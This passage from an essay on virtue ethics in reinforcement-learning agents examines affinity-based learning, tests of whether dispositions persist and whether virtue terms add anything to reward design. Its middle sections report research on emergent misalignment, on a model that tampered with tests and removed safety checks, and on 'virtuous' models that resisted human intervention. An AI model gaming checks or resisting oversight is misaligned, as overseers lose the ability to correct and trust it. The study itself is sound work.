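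The agents may also have learned to match without considering what their partners wanted. If the satisfaction affinity used the same program as the trait affinities, both agents would have had a prior that favoured the first option with positive satisfaction. Because both have a goal of 30 and see the same options, this prior would have led them to the same choice in many scenes.

### Virtues with a minus sign

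Vishwanath and Omlin base their use of "virtue" on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that virtues belong to social practices, which are cooperative activities with their own rules and aims. Chess, for instance, calls for analytic skill and competitive intensity. Vishwanath and Omlin argue that the numbers in *Fog of Love* are virtues in this sense because players are meant to excel at them, but stress that these are functional virtues, not human ones.

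The game picks goals at random, and a goal can be negative. When an agent with an affinity for sincerity has a sincerity goal of −4, the program favours options that make it less sincere and counts reaching −4 as a success. The affinity is therefore for reaching the target, not for being sincere. One can defend this as role-playing, since a good actor may have to play a liar. But the experiment then measures the actor's skill, and the names of the six traits make no difference to the result.

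The scoring also doesn't count excess as failure, so an agent with a gentleness goal of 4 succeeds if it ends at 5. The localised affinity stops pushing once the agent reaches its goal, so it is at least aimed at a definite amount, but nothing moves an agent back if it overshoots.

Vishwanath and Omlin see the mean in the balance an agent finds between its prior and its reward. They compare the prior to a role model and say that people need not copy a role model completely, because they face different challenges. The bribery example shows why this balance is not Aristotle's mean. At $\lambda = 5$, the official settles on an honesty rate of 0.8, between the prior's 0.9 and the 0 that would maximize reward. This is a compromise between a good example and a temptation, and a larger bribe moves it toward corruption. Aristotle's mean lies between two vices, and a larger bribe does not make it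 right to take bribes more often.

Treating a virtue as a frequency raises a further difficulty. An official who accepts one bribe in ten, at random, is not moderately honest. If breaking the rule is sometimes right, such as when a child needs medicine, practical wisdom consists in telling those cases from the rest. A state-dependent prior can mark them only if the designer has already identified them.

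### Practice, or a teacher's hand

In Aristotle's account, people become just by doing just acts, but the penalty in affinity-based learning does not require the agent to act justly first. Suppose the official starts at an honesty rate of 0.5, the prior is 0.9, and neither act is rewarded. With $\lambda = 1$ and a step of 0.05 along the slope of the objective, its honesty rises by $0.05 \times 2 \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 0.04$, to 0.54. The calculation uses only the current probability and the prior, so the result is the same whether the official has just refused a bribe, taken one, or done nothing. The algorithm that Maree and Omlin used trains on stored observations, so the agent must have met the situation, but it need never have tried the act that the prior favours. The kind agents of Tennant and colleagues, by contrast, had to cooperate before cooperation could become more likely.

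A defender could compare the prior to upbringing. Aristotle's learners also start with a pattern supplied by someone else and act on it before they see its point. Parents teach a child honesty rather than leaving the child to discover it by trial and error. On this view, the penalty corresponds to a teacher's repeated corrections, the reward corresponds to the pupil's own experience of the consequences of acting, and character forms from both.

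The comparison is fair for the start of an education, but a teacher aims to become unnecessary. In Vigani's example, parents go from telling a child to say "thank you" to raising an eyebrow. Ghasemi and Crowley suggest changing $\lambda$ on a schedule during training, which would let a designer withdraw the penalty gradually. If the bribe still pays 1 and learning continues, the official's best honesty rate falls from 0.8 at $\lambda = 5$ to 0.4 at $\lambda = 1$, and reaches 0 when $\lambda$ is about 0.56. The official never comes to value honesty, because nothing in the objective lets practice change the official's values. Ghasemi and Crowley nevertheless expect the method to keep policies close to ethically preferred behaviour "even as incentives, partners, or contexts shift". The formula supports this only for shifts that are small compared with $\lambda$.

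Vishwanath and Omlin also value the method because people can understand the agents it produces. An observer can learn from the prior what the designer wanted, but not what the agent will do or why. With a prior of 0.9 and $\lambda = 1$, for example, the official takes most of the bribes. *Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov Models* (2022) reports that the investment agents took more risk for younger customers and that the method by itself didn't explain why. Answering such questions required a second model, built to reproduce the agents' strategies.

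### Who formed the prior?

Berberich and Diepold left the eudaimonic reward unspecified. Affinity-based learning moves this problem from the reward function to the prior, where designers must still specify virtuous behaviour. Vishwanath and colleagues answer that designers usually know how to behave in a particular context, even if they disagree about ethics in general. They want an agent that behaves as well as people do in that context, and they accept that its designers will sometimes be wrong. They add that a well-trained agent might occasionally make a choice that its designers later recognise as better than their own.

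The first part of this is reasonable for a border office with one kind of bribe. Ghasemi and Crowley point out that writing a prior becomes hard as problems grow more complex. The program in *Fog of Love* could use a very simple rule because each option was labelled with its effect on each trait. Real options don't come with labels like "gentleness +1", and someone who could supply them reliably would already have much of the discernment that the agent is meant to acquire. The penalty also works against an agent that improves on its makers. If the official found a better way to act that the prior did not include, it would incur a penalty for each departure from the prior, and a larger $\lambda$ would increase that penalty.

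The teachers in Aristotle's account face a similar question, since someone had to bring them up too. They can at least reconsider what they teach when a pupil objects or a case turns out badly, whereas the priors in these experiments stayed as the designer wrote them. Ghasemi and Crowley want priors that people can update as norms change, and they suggest that agents could learn virtuous patterns from imperfect models such as human demonstrations or selected records of behaviour.

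With learned priors, the designer would not have to write every number, but the agent would also pick up the faults of whoever it learned from. The official's training in the bribery example would be the same whether the 0.9 came from a designer who thinks honesty has rare exceptions or from the records of an office where officials take one bribe in ten.

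## Whether learned dispositions persist in new situations

Aristotle held that virtue requires a firm character. Training can make an official honest nine times in ten, but we can only see whether that tendency is firm when something changes. Ghasemi and Crowley define virtues as dispositions of the policy, meaning relatively stable habits that persist when incentives, partners or contexts change. By this definition, a high score in training is weak evidence of virtue, because everything that rewarded the behaviour is still in place.

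### The tests that Ghasemi and Crowley propose

They propose two tests, but they don't set out a procedure for either and report no results. In an *incentive flip*, presumably, the act that used to be rewarded no longer is, and its opposite earns more reward. In a *partner swap*, the agent interacts with different partners from those it learned with. They call whatever survives these changes "disposition retention".

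The tests belong to a programme with four parts. New agents would pick up some of their good habits by observing agents that already behave well. Designers would use affinity-based learning to keep policies near a virtuous prior. They would also draw on non-Western ethical traditions, for example by rewarding low-impact, reversible acts in the spirit of the Daoist idea of *wu-wei*. Finally, they would use multi-objective learning, which gives the agent a separate reward for each value instead of one total.

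Suppose one policy scores 8 for honesty and 3 for compassion, a second scores 6 and 6, and a third scores 5 and 5. The designer can discard the third, because the second beats it on both counts. Neither of the first two beats the other on both, so someone has to choose between them, and anyone can see what the choice gave up. Ghasemi and Crowley value that transparency, but they leave open whether all such guidance ends up as a single number again.

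They also sketch a controller that could combine these parts. It first blocks forbidden acts, then decides whether a virtue policy or a utilitarian policy should handle the situation. They suggest training it to value reputation and consistency, so that it resists drifting when incentives or partners change. But reputation is also an incentive, and it brings no benefit among strangers who will never meet the agent again. Switching the agent to such partners would therefore be a particularly good test of this design.

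### A test for a generous agent

A hypothetical experiment shows what a full test of persistence would need. In each round, a simulated agent finds food and meets a hungry partner. The agent can eat the food, which earns a reward of 1, or give it away. During training, the designer adds a reward of 2 for each gift, and the agent learns to give. The designer then stops rewarding gifts, while the agent keeps learning.

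After long training, a Q-learner that has a learning rate of 0.1 and ignores later rewards has estimates of 2 for giving and 1 for eating. As with the returned purses, each unrewarded gift multiplies the estimate for giving by 0.9. After seven gifts that estimate is $2 \times 0.9^7 \approx 0.96$, so the agent starts eating the food. An experimenter who stopped watching after five rounds would have reported that the disposition to give fully persisted.

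The amount of practice hardly changes how many more times this agent gives. After 20 rewarded gifts, its estimate for giving would have been about 1.76 and it would have given six more times, compared with the seven times it gives after 1,000. Aristotle thought practice made a character firmer, so the experimenter should train some agents for much longer than others and see whether the extra practice has a larger effect than the learning rule predicts.

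The test also needs a baseline, because even an agent that nobody trained to be generous makes some gifts at random. If $g$ is the share of rounds in which an agent gives, one reasonable measure is

$$\text{retention} = \frac{g_{\text{after}} - g_{\text{untrained}}}{g_{\text{before}} - g_{\text{untrained}}}$$

where the untrained agents have learned only under the new rewards. If the trained agents gave in 95% of rounds before the change and 65% after it, and the untrained ones give in 15%, retention is $0.50/0.80$, or about 63%.

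That could still just mean that the agents learn slowly. A second control group could learn a habit with no moral content, such as painting parcels blue, for the same reward and the same number of rounds. If those agents also keep 63% of their habit after the reward stops, generosity is no more persistent than painting.

The last change makes some gifts harmful to the partner. A generous agent should withhold these, as with the peanuts and the allergic boy. The experimenter could first let all the agents learn separately that spoiled food makes anyone who eats it ill, then put spoiled food in some of the parcels.

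| When gifts stop paying | When the food is spoiled | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops giving | Stops giving | It gave because gifts paid |
| Goes on giving | Goes on giving | It has a habit of handing over parcels |
| Goes on giving fresh food | Stops giving | Its giving depends on what the gift does for the partner |

The last result would be the most impressive, but a designer could have produced it by building in an intrinsic reward for the partner's health. The experimenter would therefore have to know everything the agent was rewarded for.

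### Frozen policies and learning ones

If the experimenter switches learning off before the incentive flip, the agent passes automatically because its policy cannot change. The purse-returning agent would pass this way, but an agent trained to steal would also keep stealing. Freezing the policy makes sense for tests with new partners or situations, because these change what the agent observes. A frozen language model can still fail an incentive flip if the text it reads describes the new incentive.

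With learning on, by contrast, a simple reward learner that keeps exploring will eventually find the best policy for its current rewards, so a learned disposition persists only for a while. To make it last, the designer has to protect something from the new rewards. A heavily weighted prior does this up to a point, but in the bribe example a large enough bribe still outweighed it.

An intrinsic reward can also make a disposition persist, depending on which reward the experimenter changes. If the game's payoffs change, the kind agent of Tennant and colleagues will carry on as before, because it learns only from its reward for cooperating. If the experimenter reverses that reward instead, the agent will learn to defect, but this is closer to replacing a person's values than to tempting them. The fairest comparison with habituation is probably to remove whatever corresponds to the parents' praise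 and leave everything else unchanged. In most of the simulations, though, that praise is the only reward. The rewards in BridgeWorld never changed, and the kind agents that stayed cooperative in mixed populations were still being rewarded for cooperating.

Testing an agent with new partners can also be misleading. Suppose an agent sees its partner's last move and trains only with partners who always cooperate. It never meets a partner who has just defected, so its estimates for that situation stay at their starting values. If it then cooperates with a partner who defects, that is a result of how the program breaks ties, not evidence of forgiveness. Unchanged generosity also isn't always the right result, since Aristotle's generous person gives to the right people. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), a study of language models in social dilemmas, notes earlier findings that ethical constraints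 can encourage cooperation but may also make models easier for selfish agents to exploit.

### From one game to others

The experiments closest to these tests use language models, programs that have learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text they receive. These models have learned far more that could apply to a new situation than a table of eight estimates can hold. Researchers can also fine-tune them, which means training them further on a particular task.

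In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a small model, Gemma2-2b, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that copied the model's previous move. The moral rewards were deontological and utilitarian, like those in their earlier simulations, and none represented a virtue. They then froze the model and tested it in four other games against an opponent that moved at random. Some of the moral strategies carried over to several of the new games.

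This changes both the partner and the situation, which is more than the earlier simulations did. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) object that the training was long and the test games resembled the training game, so the result does not clearly prove general learning. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the labels of the two acts as a check, the model they had trained to be selfish looked moral. It seems to have learned, at least in part, to produce a certain label regardless of its meaning. A morally trained model could also do well in a new game by repeating the label for cooperation, so transfer between games with the same labels is weaker evidence than it first appears.

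In the same study, Tennant and colleagues also changed the reward while a model was still learning. They rewarded it for its own points for 500 episodes, then switched to a moral reward, and found that it could unlearn its selfish strategy. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct a selfish model, but a firm moral disposition would have to survive the opposite switch, from moral rewards to selfish ones. A model that unlearns selfish behavior so readily might well unlearn moral behavior too.

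### From some dilemmas to others

An and Du tested a wider kind of transfer. They took 680 two-option moral dilemmas on which people disagree, such as whether to help a dying mother end her life. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and picked an option each time. "Virtue" in this experiment therefore means what Claude chose when asked to reason as a virtue ethicist.

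An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the three theories did not all agree, trained the model Qwen3-4B on 119 of them by reinforcement learning, and tested it on 50 others. Each training run used one theory, and the model got 3 points for choosing that theory's option, −1 for the other option and −3 for an unclear answer. It also got 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords that appeared in its reasoning, up to a total of 2. As An and Du point out, the keywords alone could never make the wrong option score higher than the right one, but the model did learn to use moral vocabulary because it was rewarded for doing so.

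The scores below measure how closely each model's choices on the 50 new dilemmas matched each theory. They are shares, so each model's scores add up to 1, apart from rounding.

| Training | Utilitarian share | Deontological share | Virtue share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Utilitarian | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Deontological | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |
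| Virtue | Not reported | Not reported | Fell from 0.586 |

The utilitarian result is large, even though An and Du report each model's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which inflates all the results. The deontological model's score peaked halfway through training and then fell.

Virtue training failed even though the model had room to improve, so the explanation An and Du suggest, that the model already leaned toward virtue, can't be the whole one. Their score exaggerates the gaps between theories, so the actual gaps have to be worked out from the published shares. The original model chose virtue's option at most about 25 percentage points more often than either of the other theories' options. Because every test dilemma splits the three theories two against one, the model must have missed virtue's option in at least about a sixth of cases.

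The successful transfer may also be shallower than it looks. In each dilemma that An and Du print, the first option is the more restrained one: refusing to kill a wounded soldier, refusing to assist a suicide, continuing to shout at an armed man without shooting him. A model could give many of the utilitarian answers by learning to prefer drastic action, or simply the second option. Reversing the order of the options would rule out the latter explanation, as swapping the labels did in the games.

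### Virtue learned from written examples

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained language models on a constitution, a written set of principles, based on Aristotelian virtue ethics. A second model criticised and rewrote answers to fit the constitution, and the trained models learned to imitate the rewritten answers, without reinforcement learning. The virtuous models refused harmful requests as reliably as models with a general "helpful and harmless" constitution, and more reliably than models trained to be subordinate to people. But they resisted human intervention more than the subordinate models did, for example when a user pressed them to give up control of a process. This difference in stated attitudes appeared even in models whose safety examples covered only ordinary harmful requests, so the training did spread to new questions. However, the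 constitution included autonomy and self-worth as well as honesty and justice, and learning from written examples is weak evidence about habituation through reward.

### How reinforced misconduct spreads

The strongest evidence that narrow training can have broad effects on an agent comes from training that produced bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

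Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that reinforcement learning can produce such misalignment too. They used o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Using automatic graders, they rewarded some copies of the model for inaccurate answers and others for accurate ones, in four domains: code, health, law and car maintenance. To test for a broader change, they gave the models 44 unrelated prompts, such as a request for ten quick ways to make money, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The models rewarded for inaccurate answers became misaligned in many of the domains. Some described themselves in their reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona.

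Imitation could hardly explain this result, because the model received only a numerical score for each answer and had no malicious text to copy. The result resembles Aristotle's warning that bad practice makes bad people, but it goes further. His account would lead one to expect bad car advice to produce no more than a careless mechanic, yet a version of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned on such advice suggested robbing a bank.

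The experiment also comes close to reversing the incentives while the model is still learning. OpenAI had already trained o3-mini to behave well, and the new grader rewarded the opposite in one narrow domain. The good conduct didn't hold, but the earlier training seems to have given the model some resistance. When Wang and colleagues ran the same training on a version that had never had safety training, it became substantially more misaligned.

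GPT-4o didn't show that resistance when it learned from written examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. If it rarely gives bad answers, the grader has few of them to reward. This is a modest version of Aristotle's remark that temperate people find it easier to abstain. The resistance is fragile, though, because it depends on the model seldom trying the behaviour that is now rewarded.

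Rewarding cheating had narrower effects. Another o3-mini model learned to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests that checked its code, and by the end of training it tried this about 80% of the time. A comparison model trained with a stricter grader almost never did. Both models scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, but the cheating model more often gave confident answers that would have required tools it didn't have and removed safety checks that got in the way of its goal. It had become more deceptive without becoming generally malicious, so how widely a learned disposition spreads depends on which act the training rewards.

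### Where the broad tendency comes from

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o by comparing its patterns of activity before and after fine-tuning. One pattern was more active in the misaligned models, and it was also strongly active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this pattern in the original model made its answers malicious, and weakening it in the misaligned models made their answers less malicious. They propose that the model learned many characters from its original training text, and that rewarding bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it.

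*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this idea by removing such a pattern throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the pattern to a model without harmful fine-tuning made its answers misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment varies across questions and that activity in the original model helps predict where it will appear.

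If this explanation is right, it limits the comparison with habituation. Aristotle's learners start with only the capacity for a character and form one through practice, whereas these models already contained the outlines of many characters, and the reward selected among them. That would explain why a single number after each answer could change the models' behaviour so much so quickly. It would also mean that the small agents in the earlier simulations, which had not been trained on text, could not generalise in this way however long they practised.

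According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the reason for the spread is contested, and tests that measure a model only after fine-tuning can count faults it already had as new ones. The paper therefore measures the change from the original model and pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one as a control, like the agents who paint parcels in the generosity experiment.

### How easily it reverses

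The effects of good training can also spread. After learning to write insecure code had made a GPT-4o model misaligned, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5% in the same number of steps. They also cite work by Joshi and colleagues in which training a model on some facts may have made it more truthful about unrelated ones.

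The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice did not fully undo the original habit. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misconduct also stayed above their original level after 180 steps. The broad malice had almost disappeared, but part of the narrow habit remained. We would expect the reverse if malice had become the model's settled character and the insecure code were only one expression of it.

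Wang and colleagues showed this reversal only for learning from written examples, so a tendency produced by reinforcement learning might be harder to remove. Still, their result shows that a tendency can be broad without being durable, whereas a disposition in Aristotle's sense is both. The insecure-code model's tendency reached across many situations, but 6,000 examples had created it and 120 were enough to suppress it. Someone who was just by Aristotle's standard would not become unjust after 120 bad lessons in a narrow subject such as car maintenance.

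In a comparable test of virtue, an experimenter would reward a language model for being generous in one setting and check that it had become generous in others. The experimenter would then reward selfishness in a single narrow task, while the model was still learning, and count the rewarded acts needed to make it selfish elsewhere. If longer practice in generosity greatly increased that number, and practice at a neutral habit did not, the result would look much more like habituation than anything in these experiments does.

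## Whether virtue terms add anything to reward design

None of these experiments has shown a learned virtue that is firm in Aristotle's sense. A critic could go further and argue that the programs never contained a virtue to test, only a reward named after one. The critic might say that the virtue models are just reward shaping. That is false in the strict sense of the term, but a similar criticism is fairer.

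### What strict reward shaping leaves alone

In loose use, reward shaping covers any extra reward that guides learning. In the strict sense, the extra reward must leave the best policy as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions meet this condition. The designer picks any function $F$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds

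$$\gamma F(s') - F(s)$$

to the reward for every move from state $s$ to state $s'$. The first move adds $\gamma F(s_1) - F(s_0)$. The second, discounted once, adds $\gamma^2 F(s_2) - \gamma F(s_1)$, so the two terms in $F(s_1)$ cancel. The same happens at every later step, and over a long life only $-F(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't change the state it started in, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and their order stays the same.

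A world with two states is enough to check this. Either the agent has a lost wallet or the owner has it. The agent starts with the wallet and receives a reward of 1 for each step in which it keeps it, and 0 for anything else. With a discount factor of 0.9, the designer sets $F$ at 3 when the owner has the wallet and 0 when the agent does. Returning the wallet then adds $0.9 \times 3 - 0 = 2.7$, leaving it with the owner adds $2.7 - 3 = -0.3$ at each step, and stealing it back adds $-3$. The last column below shows what happens if the designer instead gives a plain bonus of 3 for each return.

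| Policy | Game alone | With strict shaping | With a plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the wallet | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Return it and leave it there | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Return it, steal it back, repeat | 0 | 0 | 15.8 |

With the plain bonus, an agent can earn rewards by stealing wallets and returning them. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs to bonuses of this kind. In one case, a program rewarded for making progress on a bicycle learned to ride in a loop and collect the rewards forever.

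Strict shaping prevents the loop, but it leaves keeping the wallet as the best policy, so it can't produce an honest agent in a world that rewards theft. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that receives no shaping rewards, but starts with the potentials built into its estimates, makes exactly the same updates. Shaping therefore only gives a learner a head start toward whatever the game already rewards. The wallet agent would begin with an estimate of 3 for anything it could do once the owner had the wallet, and experience would then correct that estimate.

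### The virtue models change what is best

The designers of virtuous agents wanted rewards that did more than speed up learning. Tennant and colleagues gave their kind agent a reward of 5 for every cooperative move and ignored its points in the game, which made cooperation the best policy where defection had been. If they had used strict shaping instead, with a potential of 5 whenever the agent's last move was cooperative, the agent would have gained 4.5 for starting to cooperate, lost 0.5 for each further round of cooperation, and lost 5 for returning to defection. These amounts cancel out, so a selfish agent with a kind partner would still do best by defecting.

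Stenseke's e-value replaces the ordinary reward. Affinity-based learning keeps the reward but adds a penalty on the policy's action probabilities, which changes which policy is optimal. In the bribery example, the penalty raised the optimal honesty rate from 0 to 0.8.

According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any change to the rewards other than rescaling or the form above may make the agent learn a worse policy for the original task, unless the designer knows more about the environment. But a kindness reward is meant to make an agent give up some of its payoff on that task. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) point out that the 1999 guarantee covers a single agent. In many of the virtue simulations, several agents learn at once, and the best policy for each depends on what the others do.

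Critics can fairly object that virtue terms relabel reward design. A designer decides which acts to reward, assigns them numerical rewards, and calls the result kindness or flourishing. The first two steps are ordinary reward design, so critics ask what the naming adds.

### A test by renaming

Computer scientists have worried about such names for half a century. McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) warned about "wishful mnemonics", which Ireson-Paine's commentary on the paper explains as program identifiers named after grand concepts such as "understand". Envisioning's glossary entry *wishful mnemonics* (2026) contrasts them with a neutral label such as "G0034". A researcher who uses the neutral label has to show that G0034 does some understanding, whereas a name like "understand" makes this easy to assume.

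We can test whether virtue terms add anything to these models by renaming courage "threshold 1" and eudaimonia "reward", then asking whether the algorithm, its predictions or its evaluation would change.

A virtue term doesn't change the algorithm, but it is still useful if it helps people predict what the program will do or notice when it goes wrong. Variable names in a climate model are useful for the same reason. The model would run exactly as before if someone renamed its temperature variable "variable 1", but the name "temperature" lets anyone who knows what temperature is predict that the model's ice should melt when the variable rises far enough, and they will suspect a bug if it doesn't.

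| Virtue term | Neutral name | What the term leads one to expect | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courage in BridgeWorld | Threshold 1 | Steadiness in many kinds of danger | Decides only whether to attempt a rescue |
| Eudaimonia in BridgeWorld | Reward | A life that goes well as a whole | Scores each response to a request |
| Kindness in Tennant and colleagues | 5 for cooperating | Concern for the partner's good | Cooperates whatever the partner needs |
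| Honesty in the bribery example | Target probability of 0.9 | Refusal of large bribes as well as small ones | Gives way as bribes grow |

BridgeWorld has one case where a virtue term is useful. Describing a threshold as "courage", on a scale from cowardice to recklessness, leads readers to expect both extremes to do badly, which the name "threshold 1" would not. The drowning rules confirm this expectation, since a fully reckless population loses as many lives in the water as a fully cowardly one. But the expectation fails for honesty, because extreme truthfulness does no harm. Courage also doesn't extend to other dangers, since it has no effect on whether an agent sets out across a bridge.

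Generosity looks more like a trait, because what an agent learns from encounters with beggars also changes whether it asks for directions. However, generous people ask for directions as readily as anyone else, so one could not predict this link from the word "generosity" alone and would have to examine the agent's internal connections.

Stenseke's evaluation would be the same if the rewards were called A, B and C, because it compares death rates. He writes that the selfish agents "only become virtuous in the sense that they learn to maximize their selfish behavior". If "virtuous" can apply in any sense to an agent that lets everyone drown, it is close to meaning "optimised".

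In the experiments of Tennant and colleagues, the neutral reward formula was sometimes a better guide to an agent's behavior than the moral description. An agent with a duty never to betray a cooperative partner preferred defectors as partners. Someone who read only the formula could have predicted this, but most people told of the duty would expect the agent to prefer cooperative partners.

Calling the official "honest" is misleading in the same way, because the official gives in to a large enough bribe. In *Fog of Love*, much of the improvement occurred even with a prior that favoured no virtue.

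### Is it consequentialism in disguise?

Stenseke anticipates the related objection that his model is consequentialism with learning added, since outcomes train his agents' virtues. He replies that outcomes only guide the learning, while the agent's character produces the act.

This is a good answer if consequentialism is a way of making decisions. The consequentialist program he sketches lists the possible acts, works out the utility of each one's consequences and performs the best act. A BridgeWorld agent on the bridge instead compares two numbers and either jumps in or walks on.

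But the reply is equally true of the Q-learning agent that returned purses, which learned its estimates from rewards and then used them to choose the act. It is also true of a program that has learned when to turn the heating on, and nobody credits that program with a character. So the reply distinguishes BridgeWorld from explicit calculation of consequences, but not from ordinary reinforcement learning.

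Many consequentialists don't recommend calculating before every act. In his thesis, Stenseke discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's point that trying to do the most good with each act could lead to worse results than following good rules. Drivers stop at a red light because the rule does good overall, even if stopping does none on a particular occasion. A consequentialist could recommend a habit of generosity for the same reason, and the view would still be consequentialist because it justifies the habit by its results. Stenseke accepts that his version of virtue ethics depends on increasing moral goods, which it evaluates through outcomes. Although his agents act from dispositions, he still judges those dispositions by their results.

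He also considers whether the model is actually deontological, since "if courage is above 0, save the agent" looks like a rule. He answers that single units in a network may follow rules while the complex behaviour of the whole network does not. That may be right about large networks, but each virtue in BridgeWorld is a single unit, so the answer doesn't apply to the agents he tested.

The general model can accommodate other theories. Stenseke suggests that if designers already know which act a situation always requires, they can fix the connection permanently, which gives the agent "the rule-following rigor of deontology". He favours a hybrid of the three theories and doesn't claim that virtue ethics is superior. He thinks it is valuable because it draws attention to things that machine ethics often ignores, such as moral character and how it develops. This defence is modest and probably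 the safest one. Even if virtue terms describe nothing in the program, they can influence the choice of experiment, because a designer who thinks in terms of virtues is more likely to ask whether a tendency will survive a change of incentives, as Ghasemi and Crowley did.

### Traits that one can inspect and copy

A better defence of the models themselves is that they represent a trait as a single number, which makes an agent's character easier to read than most ordinary policies. An observer can follow an agent's generosity over time and compare it with another agent's. An agent can adopt an exemplar's whole character by copying three numbers.

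These advantages are real, and they come from having a few parameters that each control a recognisable part of behaviour. A heating system with one dial for economy and another for comfort could offer an engineer the same benefit. A table of Q-values can also be copied, but an observer would learn much less from its thousands of entries.

The advantage also shrinks as agents become more capable. Stenseke says that the inner workings of a large enough network might be as impenetrable as a human brain. The designer could still call one part of it the "courage network", but nobody could check whether the name was accurate by reading a number.

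Researchers can sometimes find a trait in a large network. For example, Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o that they linked to malicious answers. Their findings would still stand if they had called it G0034. They also had evidence of what the pattern did before they had a reason to name it, whereas the designers of the virtue models chose the names first. The best example of a measurable trait is a vice that nobody set out to build, which is a little awkward for those designers.

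### Does a virtue need only to do a virtue's job?

Functionalism about virtue is the view that anything that plays the right role in an agent counts as a virtue, whatever it consists of. Similarly, if a heart is whatever pumps the blood, a mechanical pump can be a heart. Stenseke relies on functionalism when he says that artificial networks can functionally carry out dispositional virtues. The view rules out the objection that a number in a program can't be courage because it is only a number. Human courage presumably also depends on parts that are not themselves brave, such as nerve cells.

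The functionalist view is demanding. A mechanical heart has to pump as much blood as a person needs, and a virtue has a larger role than a heart. Courage makes someone notice danger, fear it to the right degree, weigh it against what is at stake and act accordingly, in illness and argument as well as in deep water. Threshold 1 does a small part of this in one kind of case, so a functionalist could reasonably call it a model of one effect of courage.

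In *Virtue in the Machine*, Gounaris, Kosteletos and Kolliniati (2025) want to judge AI systems by their behaviour and achievements in society rather than their internal processes. They start from Aristotle's broad sense of *arete*, or excellence, in which seeing clearly is the virtue of an eye. In this sense, low-risk systems can count as virtuous if they meet the instrumental, functional and intellectual criteria for their work. They think it is debatable whether moral virtue can apply to a machine, because moral virtue requires freedom of choice and a machine's designers have already set its purpose.

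This is a coherent use of the word, but it makes virtue a much less demanding standard. Their examples of minimal-risk systems include spam filters, and a filter that catches all the spam and nothing else could be called "good at its job" instead of "virtuous" with no loss of meaning. They also doubt that Aristotelian ethics can guide the design of systems for border control, where national security may conflict with a duty to protect asylum seekers. The simplified border game that Vishwanath and colleagues proposed left out that conflict.

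The philosophers Behdadi and Munthe think that the wider debate over artificial moral agents focuses too much on the dispute between functionalist and standard conceptions of agency. They would rather ask how far such machines should take part in human practices that normally assume responsible participants. For the virtue models, that would mean asking what we could rely on an agent for. In the bribery example, we can tell that the official should not run a border post without knowing which theory of virtue is correct.

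### Whether Stenseke changed his mind

Stenseke himself has become a sharp critic of building machines from moral theories. In *The Use and Abuse of Normative Ethics for Moral Machines* (2023), he argues that machines lack the resources that would justify using normative theory at all, now and for the foreseeable future. His thesis lists some of these resources, none of which BridgeWorld's agents have: the kind of thinking each theory relies on, such as causal reasoning for a theory about outcomes; the ability to consider more than one theory; and an understanding that other people have minds.

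The thesis includes a story about three robots, each built on a different moral theory. AristoMatic, the virtuous one, tries to learn courage by imitating thrill-seekers. It mistakes their bravado for courage and rushes into a burning building without equipment, which makes the firefighters' job harder. The praise/blame agents went wrong similarly when praise pushed them toward recklessness.

Stenseke also describes four steps between a theory and a working machine. Developers have to interpret the theory, turn it into guidance for decisions, translate that guidance into an algorithm and run it in some environment. They have choices at every step, and he concludes that no moral theory has one obvious implementation. If many different programs could be called implementations of virtue ethics, then a low death rate in BridgeWorld supports one set of choices but is little evidence about virtue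 ethics.

He now recommends starting with a human practice. Developers of a companion robot for the elderly would first study what good care involves and what the robot can do. If no feasible machine would improve that care, they should do something else. The theory of virtue then serves as a general plan that developers fill in for each job.

Stenseke lost confidence in the method and reinterpreted his virtue model, but he did not withdraw it. His critical paper is in the proceedings of the 2022 Robophilosophy conference, so it dates from about the same time as BridgeWorld. In his thesis, he reports a commentator's remark that his work contains a "plot twist", with the first three papers more optimistic than the other four. He accepts that readers could turn some of the later arguments against the earlier papers, but he includes the virtue papers in the thesis and still lists them among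 its contributions.

### One number or several

The models considered so far mostly give the agent one number to maximise, even when it is supposed to have several virtues. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether all ethical guidance must take that form. If it must, they say, the problem may be with standard reinforcement learning itself and not only with particular designs.

Vector-valued rewards keep the virtues apart for a while. Suppose that an agent talks to patients, and its designer scores honesty and compassion separately.

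| Policy | Honesty | Compassion | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 8 | 3 | 11 | 24 |
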